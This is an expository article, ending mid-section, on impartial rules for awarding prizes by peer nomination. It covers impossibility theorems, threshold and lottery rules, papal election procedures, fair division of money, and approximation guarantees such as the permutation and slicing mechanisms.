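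Olckers and Walsh are less confident, because people who are indifferent have no more reason to report honestly than dishonestly. No one can do better by changing their own nomination, whatever the others do, so every possible combination of nominations is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone except member 3 thinks 3 deserves the prize, but they all nominate at random to save time. The default member may well win, yet nobody has a selfish reason to vote differently. Olckers and Walsh point out that some models avoid this problem by assuming that people prefer to tell the truth when it does not affect their own chances.

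That assumption is less demanding than it may seem. Under plurality rule, voting honestly can make a member lose the prize, so an honest voter must value honesty more than winning. Under an impartial rule, a member's vote cannot affect whether they win, so a slight preference for honesty is enough. But other slight preferences also become decisive. Reading the candidates' work takes effort, and a member who expects no benefit from an accurate vote may not bother.

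Members can also collude by trading votes. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (2013) describes a related method for dividing a reward, under which people have no direct incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, and concludes that this makes the method extremely vulnerable to collusion. Partition methods have the same weakness. In the group of seven, members 5 and 6 could agree to nominate each other. Keeping the promise doesn't reduce either member's own chances, and it gives each of them one of the two votes needed to become a local winner.

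Paying people for honest reports would give them a positive reason to tell the truth, but Olckers and Walsh note that this approach hardly applies when the reports are pure opinion. Members can always insist that their nominations were sincere.

Friendships and rivalries are harder to deal with, because they give people a reason to lie even under an impartial rule. Bloch and colleagues model a group whose members all know who deserves the prize, but whose organisers do not know who is friends or enemies with whom. They show that with four or more members, no rule, even one that uses lotteries, can guarantee choosing a deserving person when there is one and also make honesty the best policy for everyone.

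For four members, the proof compares two situations. In the first, only member 1 deserves the prize, and 1 and 2 are enemies. In the second, only member 4 deserves it, and 3 and 4 are enemies. All other pairs are neutral. Each member reports who deserves the prize and who their own friends and enemies are.

When everyone reports honestly in the first situation, member 1 wins for certain. Suppose members 1 and 2 then switch, one after the other, to the reports they would make in the second situation. Member 1's switch can't change 1's own chance of winning, and member 2's switch can't reduce it, or else 2 would gain by lying to hurt an enemy. So 1 still wins for certain after both switches.

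Next, suppose everyone reports honestly in the second situation, where member 4 wins for certain, and then members 4 and 3 switch to their reports from the first. By the same reasoning, 4 still wins for certain. But both sequences of switches end with the same reports, in which members 1 and 2 describe the second situation and members 3 and 4 describe the first. Members 1 and 4 would therefore both be certain to win the single prize, which is impossible.

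The organisers can do better if they know which members are neutral towards each other. Under Bloch and colleagues' rule, only reports from neutral members count towards whether a candidate is deserving, and all deserving candidates have an equal chance of winning. Neutral judges have no reason to lie, since they can't affect their own chances or those of their friends and enemies. If every two members have at least one neutral judge in common, the rule always chooses a deserving person when there is one. A small field where most people are friends or rivals may not have enough neutral judges.

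## Which relaxations remove the conflict over a single prize?

Holzman and Moulin's impossibility result applies to a group that must always give a single prize to one member. If the group may award extra prizes or withhold the prize, an impartial rule can satisfy both positive and negative unanimity. A lottery cannot satisfy both, but it allows a secret ballot, in which the organisers learn only how many nominations each member received. The group of seven from the previous section illustrates the differences, where members 3 and 6 had three nominations each and member 2 had one.

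| Rule | Positive unanimity | Negative unanimity | Secret ballot | Result in the group of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with runners-up | yes | yes | no | 3 and 6 both win |
| Threshold of four votes | yes | yes | yes | nobody wins |
| One ballot drawn at random | no | yes | yes | 3 or 6 (3/7 each), or 2 (1/7) |

### More than one winner

Plurality rule tempts members to withhold a vote from a close rival. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, remove the temptation by also giving a prize to anyone who could have won by voting differently. Their rule, *plurality with runners-up*, has two parts:

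- If one member leads by exactly one vote, that member wins, and so does every runner-up who nominated the leader.
- In all other cases, the member or members with the most nominations win, and nobody else does.

Tamura (2015), in *Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes*, gives a shorter description. Members win exactly when they would have the most nominations, alone or tied, if the organisers ignored their own ballot. This makes the rule impartial. To see that the two descriptions agree, ignore member 6's ballot and compare 6's total with the highest total among the others:

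- **Member 6 is ahead.** The vote that 6 casts can at most bring a rival level, so 6 still leads and wins.
- **Member 6 is level with the best rival.** If 6 votes for a rival who is level, that rival leads by one, and 6 wins as a runner-up who nominated the leader. If 6 votes for anyone else, 6 ties for the lead and wins.
- **Member 6 is behind.** No vote by 6 can bring 6 level. Nor can 6 win as a runner-up, because a leader who is one vote ahead thanks to 6 would have been level with 6 otherwise. So 6 loses.

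When there can be several winners, positive unanimity requires a unanimous favourite to win alone. This holds in groups of four or more, where such a favourite leads by at least two votes. It fails in groups of three, where the favourite leads by only one vote and the favourite's own nominee also wins. Negative unanimity holds because a runner-up without nominations could win only if the leader had one vote and nobody else had any, which cannot happen when everyone must nominate somebody.

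The drawback is that many members may win. Suppose that in a group of five, member 1 nominates 2, member 2 nominates 3, and so on, with member 5 nominating 1. Everyone has one vote, so all five win. If member 1 nominates 3 instead, member 3 has two votes, members 1, 4 and 5 have one each, and member 2 has none. Of the three runners-up, only member 1 nominated 3, so the winners are 1 and 3.

When member 1 switches, three colleagues lose their prizes, which Olckers and Walsh consider a drawback of the rule. The switch may also benefit member 1, since an award may be worth more when fewer people receive it. Impartiality removes the incentive to lie only if members care about whether they win and not about how many others do.

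There can be many winners only when their vote totals are low. If the leaders tie with five votes each, for example, they make up at most a fifth of the group.

Tamura and Ohseto also have a version with at most two winners, which breaks ties by a fixed order of the members. A member wins if they would come first, after any tie-break, with their own ballot ignored. The leader when all ballots count always wins, and anyone else who wins must have voted for the leader. Removing any one of the leader's votes gives the same totals, and only one person comes first under those totals, so there can be at most one extra winner. If the order is 1 to 5, only member 1 wins in the circle of nominations, and members 1 and 3 win after the switch. This version isn't symmetric, because member 1 wins the circle only by being first in the order.

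A rule that treats everyone alike cannot avoid the crowd of winners. Tamura considers impartial rules that always choose somebody and satisfy three other conditions:

- **Symmetry:** This is Samet and Schmeidler's version, about swapping names.
- **Anonymity:** If two members exchange nominations, nobody else's result changes.
- **Monotonicity:** If several winners each gain a vote from someone who had not nominated any of them, they all still win.

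Such a rule must always choose at least the winners that plurality with runners-up chooses. In the circle of nominations, symmetry requires that either everyone wins or no one does, so everyone must win. By anonymity, everyone must also win in every other case where each member receives one vote.

Now suppose the leaders have two votes each. If one vote moves from each leader to a member who has none, everyone has one vote and everyone wins. By monotonicity, the leaders still win when the votes move back. Repeating this argument covers leaders with three or more votes.

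The remaining case is a runner-up who nominated a leader and trails that leader by one vote. If this runner-up had instead nominated someone without votes, they would have tied for the lead and therefore won. By impartiality, the runner-up must win anyway.

Anonymity in this sense does not allow a secret ballot. After member 1's switch in the group of five, suppose that members 1 and 4 exchange nominations, so that 1 nominates 5 and 4 nominates 3. The totals stay the same, but the winners change from 3 and 1 to 3 and 4. The organisers therefore need to know how the runners-up voted, though only when someone leads by a single vote. Tamura and Ohseto show that, even with several winners, any impartial rule that uses only the totals and always chooses somebody must violate positive unanimity.

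### No winner

The impartial quota rule for group identification can also award a single prize if the quota is high enough. When each of the n members nominates one other person, two people cannot both get more than n/2 votes. The *threshold rule* therefore sets a quota above n/2 and awards no prize if nobody reaches it.

Olckers and Walsh report a theorem by Mackenzie about rules that award at most one prize and don't use chance. Of these, only threshold rules combine impartiality with a secret ballot, monotonicity, positive unanimity and equal treatment of candidates.

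As in Holzman and Moulin's proof about ballots without names, whether member 3 wins can depend only on 3's own total. By monotonicity, 3 needs some minimum total to win. Equal treatment makes this minimum the same for everyone, and positive unanimity means a member can reach it. If the minimum were half of the votes or less, two members could reach it at once, but there is only one prize.

The Catholic Church has long elected popes by a similar rule. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council required the support of two thirds of the cardinals. If nobody reaches that threshold, the cardinals vote again. In 1621 Gregory XV banned cardinals from voting for themselves, which made each round impartial. To enforce the ban while keeping almost all votes secret, the ballots had concealed signatures, which officials checked only if someone had exactly the number of votes needed to win.

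Pius XII removed the signatures in 1945, which made the ban unenforceable, and raised the threshold by one vote. Later popes lowered it in 1962, raised it in 1975 and lowered it again in 1996. The extra vote ensures that two thirds of the electors support the winner even without counting his own vote, but it does not restore impartiality. With 120 electors, for example, it raises the threshold from 80 to 81, so a cardinal with 80 votes from others wins only if he votes for himself.

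No other threshold would solve this problem. If members may vote for themselves and only the totals matter, any shift of one vote from one person to another could come from member 3 changing their own ballot. Impartiality therefore requires that such a shift never affect whether member 3 wins. This means member 3 must always win or never win, and the same is true of everyone else.

Even with a ban on self-votes, impartiality applies only to one round at a time. A cardinal may refuse to support a rival in the hope of winning a later round. The deadlock rules give cardinals another reason to withhold a vote. After 33 or 34 failed rounds, the two cardinals with the most votes in the last round become finalists, and neither may vote from then on. A cardinal just behind second place in that round may be able to reach the final by not voting for the rival ahead of him.

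### Drawing one ballot at random

A group that must award its prize and wants a secret ballot can draw one ballot at random and give the prize to the person named on it. This rule is called *uniform random dictatorship* because one randomly chosen member decides. Each member's chance of winning equals their share of the votes. The rule is impartial because members cannot win if their own ballot is drawn, whomever they named, and their ballot has no effect if another is drawn.

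Mackenzie proved that this is the only impartial lottery that allows a secret ballot and satisfies negative unanimity. Again, a member's chance can depend only on that member's own total. Since somebody always wins, moving a vote from member 1 to member 2 must raise 2's chance by as much as it lowers 1's, whatever their totals were. Every vote therefore adds the same amount to a member's chance. Under negative unanimity, members without votes have no chance, so each of the n votes must add 1/n.

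The drawback is that a member whom all the others nominate may still lose. In a group of seven, this member has six votes and a 6/7 chance of winning. Otherwise the prize goes to the favourite's own nominee, who has only one supporter. Holzman and Moulin proved that other impartial lotteries that satisfy negative unanimity and treat members alike do no better.

In a large group, a unanimous favourite is very likely to win, but a candidate with 60 of 100 votes loses 40% of the time, possibly to someone with a single vote. The rule makes more sense when no candidate has broad support, and Mackenzie suggests considering it as a last resort for a deadlocked conclave.

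### When everyone knows who deserves to win

Honesty is an equilibrium if nobody gains by lying when everyone else is honest, and requiring this is weaker than requiring impartiality. Olckers and Walsh give an example with three members who all know that member 1 is best, member 2 is second and member 3 is last. Each member ranks the other two. If members 1 and 3 are honest, member 1 ranks 2 above 3, and member 3 ranks 1 above 2. These reports fix member 2 in second place, so member 2 cannot gain by lying.

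However, honesty may not be the only equilibrium. In *Picking the Winners*, Amorós (2009) designs a procedure for a jury made up of all the contestants in which the deserving person always wins in equilibrium. The jurors all know who deserves the prize, but the organisers do not. Each juror most wants to win, but otherwise prefers the deserving person to anybody else.

The jurors speak in turn:

1. Member 1 names a winner. If this is somebody else, that person wins and the procedure ends.
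2. If member 1 names themselves, the turn passes to member 2, who has the same choice, and so on.
3. If the turn reaches the last member, whoever that member names wins, even if it is themselves.

Assuming everyone foresees what later speakers will do, the solution can be found by working backwards. In a group of four, member 4 would take the prize if the turn reached them. Member 3 cannot win by speaking, because naming themselves only passes the turn to 4. So if someone other than 3 deserves the prize, 3 names that person. Member 2 can then do no better than name the deserving person too, or pass the turn to 3 if 2 deserves the prize. The same reasoning applies to member 1.

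The difficult case is when member 3 deserves the prize, but member 3 still wins. If the turn reaches member 3, they have to give the prize to someone else of their choice. If they would choose member 2, then member 2 would pass the turn to them and win. Member 1 foresees this and names member 3 at once. If member 3 would choose anyone other than member 2, then member 2 cannot win and names member 3.

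With only three members, nobody can correct the second-last speaker's choice. Suppose member 2 deserves the prize and would rather give it to member 1 than to member 3. Member 1 passes the turn, member 2 names member 1, and member 1 wins instead of member 2.

Amorós also explains why the procedure relies on an equilibrium. Jurors in the model may care which of the undeserving contestants wins, so honesty could be the best policy whatever others do only if the organisers could identify a juror who is unbiased about every contestant. A jury of contestants has no such juror. An equilibrium requires only that, for every two contestants, the organisers can identify a juror who is fair between them, and any third contestant qualifies.

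The procedure depends on these assumptions about knowledge and motives. Normally member 1 names the winner and nobody else needs to speak, so if members disagree about merit, member 1's opinion may be the only one that counts. Members who care only about their own chances also have no reason to name the deserving person. Holzman and Moulin's theory allows for both differing opinions and selfish members, so the procedure does not overturn their impossibility result.

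Amorós returned to this kind of jury in *A natural mechanism to choose the deserving winner* (2011). *A mechanism to pick the deserving winner* proposes voting by veto as an alternative. In *Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies* (2025), Amorós shows that the 2011 mechanism fails if jurors may have enemies. The procedure described above has the same weakness, because member 1 can name somebody else if member 1's enemy deserves the prize.

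The 2025 mechanism limits this power. A juror who names their enemy still decides the outcome at once, and a juror who names themselves still passes the turn. But if a juror names anyone else, a second juror who is impartial between that person and the enemy chooses between the two. This works only if, for every two members, there is a third who is an enemy of neither. The organisers must also know who everyone's enemies are and choose a suitable speaking order.

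The rule of Bloch and colleagues also relies on neutral judges, but it does not need an equilibrium, because the members in their model do not mind which neutral colleague wins.

### Dividing the prize

If the prize is money, the group can share it. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) study rules under which each partner reports how much the others deserve relative to one another, but not what they deserve themselves. A partner might report that partner 1 deserves twice as much as partner 2. Besides being impartial, the rule must respect consensus, which means that if one division fits all the reports, the partners receive it.

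With three partners, these two conditions determine every share. The table shows how they would divide $60:

| Partner | Report | Division that fits the other two reports (1, 2, 3) | Amount received |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 and 3 deserve the same | $24, $12, $24 | $24 |
| **2** | 1 and 3 deserve the same | $30, $15, $15 | $15 |
| **3** | 1 deserves twice as much as 2 | $20, $20, $20 | $20 |

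Partner 1 could have reported that partner 3 deserves twice as much as partner 2. All three reports would then agree with the first division, and consensus would give partner 1 $24. Impartiality therefore requires that partner 1 receive $24 whatever they report. The same argument fixes the other two shares.

The three shares add up to only $59, and giving any partner the last dollar would break one of the conditions. De Clippel and colleagues prove that three partners receive the full amount only when their reports agree. The risk of losing money at least gives the partners a shared reason to settle their differences before they report.

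With four or more partners, a rule can distribute all the money. It splits the sum into as many equal parts as there are partners and assigns a different partner to each part as its *residual claimant*. For each part, the rule ignores the claimant's report, gives the other partners their shares, and leaves the rest to the claimant. No partner's report affects their own share of any part. If everyone agrees on the division, the remainder equals the claimant's agreed share.

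This method needs a fourth partner because someone must still compare the others when the rule ignores the claimant. If partner 3 is the claimant, a group of three has nobody left to compare partners 1 and 2, but in a group of four, partner 4 can do it.

When several partners compare the same two people, the rule combines their ratios, for example by taking the arithmetic or geometric mean. To calculate a partner's share, the rule adds up the combined ratios of each other partner's share to that partner's, adds 1, and divides 1 by the total. With the harmonic mean, the shares can add up to more than the whole.

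Respecting consensus is a mild requirement, since it applies only when all the reports fit together. De Clippel and colleagues show that no rule can meet a stronger requirement, that the division match the ratio between any two partners when everyone who compares them agrees on it. Suppose that in a group of four, everyone who compares a given pair agrees that 1 deserves twice as much as 2, 2 twice as much as 3, 3 twice as much as 4, and 4 twice as much as 1. Each report is consistent because it leaves out its author, but no division can satisfy all four ratios. When the reports nearly agree on a division, however, the rules for four or more partners produce one close to it.

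Olckers and Walsh note that Spliddit, an online tool for fair division, has used the method to divide credit for joint projects. The shares could also be used as the partners' chances of winning an indivisible prize. This would not contradict Holzman and Moulin's impossibility result, because partners in the basic model must give each of the others a positive share and so cannot report that one colleague deserves everything or that another deserves nothing.

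## How close can an impartial rule come to the most-nominated member?

An impartial rule for a single prize cannot always choose the member with the most nominations, but it may be able to choose someone with almost as many. Computer scientists study how close it can come by representing the nominations as a *nomination graph*, which has a point for each member and an arrow from each member to everyone they nominate. A member's votes are the arrows that point to them.

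The usual measure is the *approximation ratio*, the share of the leader's votes that the winner is sure to have, where the leader is the member with the most votes. If the rule uses chance, the ratio is based on the winner's average number of votes. When the leader has 100 votes, a rule with a ratio of 1/2 could always choose someone with 50, or it could toss a coin between the leader and someone with none. The ratio describes the worst case, so a rule may do much better in most groups.

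If members may abstain, any impartial rule that doesn't use chance has a ratio of zero. Alon and colleagues proved that such a rule sometimes gives the prize to someone with no votes when another member has some.

If everyone must nominate exactly one person, the best ratio an impartial rule can guarantee without using chance is 1/(n − 1), or 1/6 in a group of seven. Always giving the prize to member 1's nominee guarantees this ratio, because the nominee has at least one nomination and nobody can have more than n − 1. No impartial rule without chance can guarantee more. Holzman and Moulin's impossibility theorem implies that under any such rule, the winner sometimes has no nominations, or has at most one when somebody else has n − 1.

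### Splitting the group at random

Rules that use chance can give a much better guarantee. In Alon and colleagues' simplest rule, a coin toss in effect makes each member either a voter or a candidate. The candidate with the most votes from the voters wins. The rule is impartial because only voters' ballots count, and voters cannot win.

Its ratio is 1/4. The leader is a candidate half of the time. Then each person who nominated the leader is a voter with probability 1/2, so on average half of the leader's votes count. The winner has at least as many counted votes as the leader, and therefore averages at least half of the leader's votes in these cases and at least a quarter overall.

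The worst case is a large group with only one vote. If member 1 nominates member 2 and everyone else abstains, the vote counts only when 1 is a voter and 2 is a candidate, which happens a quarter of the time. According to *Optimal Impartial Selection*, the rule guarantees 3/8 of the leader's votes if the leader has two or three, and about 0.44 if the leader has ten. The guarantee approaches 1/2 as the leader's votes increase.

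No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated member. Suppose that members 1 and 2 nominate each other and everyone else abstains. At least one of them, say member 1, has no more than an even chance of winning. If member 1 instead abstains, that chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but member 1 is now the only member with a nomination. The winner therefore has at most half a nomination on average, while the most-nominated member has one.

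### Considering members in a random order

Alon and colleagues conjectured that some rule reaches 1/2. They tried a rule that removes members one at a time, each time removing the member with the fewest votes from those already removed and breaking ties at random. The last member left wins. The rule works well when there is only one vote but badly in some larger groups.

Suppose 1,000 people nominate member 1, and each of those 1,000 has 100 supporters of their own, whom nobody nominates. The rule counts only votes from people it has already removed, and it first removes people who have no such votes. It removes about ten of member 1's supporters before any of their own supporters. Once it has removed everyone without nominations, each of member 1's remaining supporters has 100 votes that count, while member 1 has only about ten, so the rule removes member 1 next. The winner has 100 votes,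 compared with member 1's 1,000, and in larger groups of this kind the ratio of the winner's votes to the most-nominated member's approaches zero.

Felix Fischer and Max Klimm proved the conjecture with a different rule, the *permutation mechanism*, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*. It works as follows:

1. Put the members in a random order. The first is the frontrunner, with no votes so far.
2. Take the next member and count their votes from people earlier in the order, ignoring any vote from the frontrunner.
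3. If this count at least equals the frontrunner's, the new member becomes the frontrunner. The old frontrunner is now out of the contest, so their vote for the new one counts too.
4. Repeat until the order ends. The last frontrunner wins.

For example, suppose that in a group of four, members 2, 3 and 4 all nominate member 1. In addition, 2 nominates 3, 3 nominates 4, and 4 nominates 2. Member 1 abstains. Member 1 then has three votes and the others have one each. If the random order is 2, 3, 1, 4, the rule proceeds like this:

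| Member considered | Votes that count | Frontrunner's votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | none | no frontrunner yet | 2 becomes the frontrunner |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 3 takes over, and 2's vote raises 3's count to one |
| **1** | 1, from member 2 | 1 | 1 takes over, and 3's vote raises 1's count to two |
| **4** | 1, from member 3 | 2 | 1 stays ahead and wins |

In the order 2, 1, 3, 4, member 1 takes over from member 2 with one vote. Member 2's vote for member 3 then brings member 3 level with member 1, and member 3 takes over. The votes that members 3 and 4 cast for member 1 don't count because both voters come after member 1 in the order, so member 3 wins with a single vote. Over all 24 orders, member 1 wins exactly when they come third or fourth. The winner averages two votes, which is two thirds of member 1's three.

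The rule is impartial because it uses a person's ballot only after that person can no longer win. Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014), in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*, give a short proof that the rule's ratio is 1/2. If j of the leader's supporters come before the leader in the order, the rule counts at least j − 1 of their votes when it reaches the leader, since it ignores at most one, the frontrunner's.

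- If the leader takes over, all j votes count.
- If not, the frontrunner must have more votes than the leader's count, and so at least j.

Each new frontrunner's count is at least as high as the last one's, so the final winner has at least j votes. In a random order, j is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to the most-nominated member's total, so it averages half that total, which gives the ratio of 1/2.

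One drawback is that the organisers read the ballots one person at a time. Fischer and Klimm also have a version that divides the members into several random batches and considers one batch at a time, which gives voters some anonymity. With k batches, the rule guarantees (k − 1)/(2k) of the leader's votes, so ten batches guarantee 45% instead of 50%. Their paper leaves open whether any rule can combine the full guarantee with more anonymity.

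### When everyone must nominate someone

The limit of 1/2 depends on a case in which almost everyone abstains. If no one may abstain, some of the nominations must form a circle. However the members are ordered, at least one nomination in the circle goes from an earlier member to a later one, so the winner of the permutation mechanism has at least one nomination.

This gives a better ratio when the leader has few votes. If the leader has only one vote, everybody has exactly one, so any winner matches the leader. If the leader has two, both supporters come before the leader a third of the time, and the winner then has two votes. Otherwise the winner has at least one. The winner therefore averages at least 4/3 votes, or two thirds of the leader's total.

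For leaders with more votes, the 2013 version of *Optimal Impartial Selection* proves a ratio of 7/12, or about 0.583. The journal version raises this to 67/108, or about 0.620. The permutation mechanism cannot guarantee more than 2/3, because in a long chain of nominations where only member 1 has two votes, it rarely chooses member 1 unless both supporters come before member 1 in the random order.

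No other impartial rule can do much better. Three profiles show this for a group of four. As in the proof of Holzman and Moulin's theorem, we can assume the rule treats members in the same position alike.

| Profile | 1 nominates | 2 nominates | 3 nominates | 4 nominates | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Everyone has a chance of 1/4 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 keeps 1/4, so 1 and 2 have at most 3/8 each |
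| **C** | 4 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 still has at most 3/8 |

In profile C, member 1 has two votes and the others have one each. The winner averages at most 11/8 votes, so the ratio of the winner's average to member 1's two votes is at most 11/16, or about 0.69. For larger groups, Fischer and Klimm's limit is (3n − 1)/4n, which approaches 3/4.

If each member casts exactly one nomination, the permutation mechanism has a ratio of exactly 2/3. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) proved this in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* by showing that when more of the leader's supporters come early in the order, rivals are no more likely to have that many early supporters themselves. The earlier proof allowed for the worst possible rivals in each order separately. The guarantee rises with the leader's total, from 2/3 for two votes to 0.70 for four and 0.73 for ten.

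Another rule does slightly better than the permutation mechanism in this setting. In groups of up to five, drawing one ballot at random guarantees more than 2/3. For larger groups, Cembrano and colleagues use a lottery between the permutation mechanism and a modified form of plurality with runners-up. The resulting ratio is 2105/3147, or about 0.669, only slightly above 2/3. They also prove that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105, or about 0.724, in groups of every size. This upper bound is lowest for groups of seven and approaches 3/4 as groups grow.

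### Leaders with many votes

In the worst cases so far, the leader has only one, two or three votes, which is unrealistic for a large group. Bousquet and colleagues show that the permutation mechanism's ratio approaches 3/4 when the leader has many votes, even if members can abstain.

The rule cannot guarantee an average of more than about three-quarters of the leader's votes. Suppose that the leader has 100 votes and a huge number of rivals have 50 each. In almost every order, at least one rival comes after all 50 of their supporters, so the leader wins only if about 50 of the leader's own supporters come before the leader. This happens about half of the time. Otherwise the winner has 50 votes, so the average is about 75.

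Bousquet and colleagues' *slicing mechanism* avoids this problem by choosing a better order:

1. **Sampling:** It draws a small random sample of members, who can vote but cannot win, and uses their votes to estimate how many votes everyone else has.
2. **Slicing:** It sorts the remaining members into slices according to these estimates.
3. **Election:** It goes through the slices from the lowest estimate to the highest and keeps one provisional winner at a time. As in the permutation mechanism, it counts people's ballots only after ruling them out.

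The leader is normally in one of the last slices, so most of the leader's supporters have been ruled out by then and their votes count. The exception is a leader whose supporters are also very popular, but then many members have almost as many votes as the leader, and the rule is very likely to find a winner who is nearly as good.

The slicing mechanism can guarantee any share of the leader's votes below 100%, if the leader has enough votes. The number needed depends on the share but not on the size of the group. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing 90% requires the leader to have more than a billion billion votes. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to reduce this number, and the rule may work well with far fewer votes, but the theorem gives no guarantee for groups of a realistic size.

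### Measuring the gap in votes

Measured as a ratio, choosing a member with no votes over a leader with one is a complete failure, even though they differ by a single vote. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) therefore proposes measuring the gap between the leader's votes and the winner's. A rule's *additive guarantee* is the largest gap that can occur, or the largest average gap if the rule uses chance. If nobody wins, the winner's total counts as zero.

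When each member nominates one person, Caragiannis and colleagues use a random sample to choose finalists. They draw a member at random k times, possibly drawing the same person more than once. The finalists are the people outside the sample whom sampled members nominate, and the finalist with the most votes from non-finalists wins. If there are no finalists, nobody wins. The rule is impartial because sampled members cannot win and finalists' votes do not count.

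The average gap has three sources:

- There are at most k finalists, so ignoring their ballots costs the leader at most k votes.
- The leader may be in the sample and therefore unable to win. This has a probability of at most k/n, so it adds at most about k votes to the average gap.
- The sample may contain none of the leader's supporters. This is unlikely if the leader has many, and costs little if the leader has few. It adds at most about n/k.

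A larger sample increases the first two losses and reduces the third. The best sample size k is proportional to √n, and so is the resulting average gap. In a group of 10,000, a sample of about 70 keeps the average gap to about 280 votes. If the most-nominated member had 2,800 votes, the winner would have at least 90% as many on average. This guarantee is far more practical than the slicing mechanism's.

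A rule can achieve a guarantee of this order without using chance. In *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) start from the threshold rule, which awards the prize only to someone with more than half of the votes. Its largest gap is about n/2. A lower threshold would reduce the gap, but several members could then reach it and help themselves by withholding votes from one another.

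The *twin threshold mechanism* deletes the ballots of members who reach a lower threshold, starting with the highest total and updating the totals after each deletion. It then awards the prize to the member with the most remaining votes, but only if that total reaches a second, higher threshold. With only one threshold, a member's ballot could decide whether a rival reaches it, and therefore whether the rule deletes the rival's ballot, which may include a vote for that member. With suitable thresholds, members who could win cannot influence which ballots the rule deletes.

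This rule guarantees a gap of at most √(8n). That is about 283 votes in a group of 10,000, compared with 5,000 for the simple threshold rule, but the simple rule's guarantee is at least as good in groups of up to about 32.

If the group can award a second prize, it can use plurality with runners-up, under which every winner is at most one vote behind the most-nominated member, whatever the size of the group.

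### When members may nominate anyone they like

The gap is larger if members may make any number of nominations. Caragiannis and colleagues draw a larger random sample and give the prize to the person outside the sample who gets the most votes from it. The average gap grows slightly faster than n to the power of 2/3, which is still a small share of the votes in a very large group.

No impartial rule can give a useful guarantee without using chance. Cembrano and colleagues prove that every impartial rule without chance has a case in which all the other members nominate one member, yet the rule chooses nobody or someone with no votes. The gap is then n − 1, which is no better than never awarding the prize. If abstentions are banned, the smallest gap a rule can guarantee is n − 2, which the group can achieve by always choosing one of member 1's nominees.

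The general proof uses a large family of profiles, but four are enough for a group of three. Suppose a rule always chooses a member with at least one vote when someone has both of the others' votes. As before, we can turn the rule into a lottery that treats members alike.

| Profile | 1 nominates | 2 nominates | 3 nominates | Chances of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
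| **B** | nobody | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| **C** | nobody | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| **D** | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2/3, 2/3, at least 0 |

In B, member 1 has changed only their own ballot and keeps a chance of 1/3, while members 2 and 3 share the rest equally. In C, member 2 keeps 1/3 for the same reason and member 3 has no votes, which leaves 2/3 for member 1. In D, member 1 keeps 2/3, and member 2 is in the same position as member 1, so member 2 must also have 2/3. These chances add up to more than 1, so no such rule exists.

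The twin threshold mechanism still gives a gap proportional to √n if each member may nominate up to a fixed number of people. The guarantee weakens as this limit rises, and is trivial once members may nominate a fixed share of the group.

### Several winners, weights and constraints

With several winners, the ratio compares the winners' total votes with the highest total for any set of the same number of members. Alon and colleagues generalise their random split by dividing the group into several parts and choosing about the same number of winners from each, based on votes from the other parts. Using two parts guarantees a ratio of at least 1/4. With more winners, it is better to use more parts, because fewer votes are then between members of the same part and so ignored. To choose 1,000 winners, for example, the group could use ten parts and take 100 from each. The guaranteed ratio approaches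 1 as the number of winners grows.

Other rules do better when there are few winners. Cembrano and colleagues describe a rule by Bjelde and colleagues that chooses up to two winners without using chance. It runs the permutation mechanism twice, once in a fixed order and once in the reverse order. Each of the leader's supporters comes before the leader in one of the two runs, so the winners together have at least as many votes as the leader, and therefore at least half as many as the top two people combined. No impartial rule without chance can guarantee a larger share. Alon and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a fixed number of winners, and the same person may win both runs.

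For rules that use chance to pick two winners, the best known ratio is 2/3, and the upper limit is 3/4. Much less is known about rules that pick three or more winners without chance. For k winners, the general guarantee is only 1/k, while the known upper limit is (k − 1)/k.

Rules for peer review often have to select many proposals at once. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) mentions one impartial rule that selects a set rated nearly as highly as the set a non-impartial rule would select. Another, PeerNomination, gains accuracy by letting the number of winners vary.

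Alon and colleagues' guarantees also extend to weighted nominations, such as scores, but the candidates with the highest total scores may not be the best. A judge who gives no score may simply not know the candidate, yet a low score from a judge with a poor opinion of the candidate adds more to the total. This problem disappears if every candidate receives the same number of scores, because the highest total is then also the highest average. Conferences often meet this condition by assigning three reviewers to each paper.

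The random split into voters and candidates can also handle constraints on who may win together, such as a ban on two winners from the same department. From the candidates, the rule chooses the permitted set with the most votes from the voters. Each vote for the best permitted set in the whole group counts with probability 1/4, and the members of that set who become candidates still form a permitted set. The winners' expected vote total is therefore at least a quarter of that best set's total. The argument fails if the group requires a winner from every department, because a set that meets this requirement may no longer meet it once some of its members become voters.

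None of these guarantees covers collusion. Alon and colleagues show that if a rule never lets two members both gain by coordinating their ballots, its ratio for k winners is at most k/(n − 1). To see why, suppose nobody votes. At least two members each have a chance of winning of at most k/(n − 1). If these two nominate each other, at least one of them must gain nothing. If that member abstains instead, they receive the only vote, but their chance is still at most k/(n − 1) because their own ballot cannot affect it. Choosing the winners at random already achieves k/n. In a group of seven with one prize, the limit is 1/6 and a random choice gives 1/7.

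### Using a prediction of the leader

The organisers may have some idea of who will get the most votes, perhaps from an outside expert. Cembrano and colleagues examine how an impartial rule can use such a prediction in the 2025 paper *Impartial Selection with Predictions*. They measure two things:

- **Consistency** is the ratio the rule guarantees when the prediction is correct.
- **Robustness** is the ratio it guarantees whether or not the prediction is correct.

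Always choosing the predicted member gives a consistency of 1 but a robustness of 0. The ordinary permutation mechanism ignores the prediction, so its consistency and robustness are both 1/2. To get something in between, Cembrano and colleagues change the random order. The predicted member gets a fixed number ρ of at least 1/2, while every other member draws a random number between 0 and 1. The rule then considers members from lowest number to highest.

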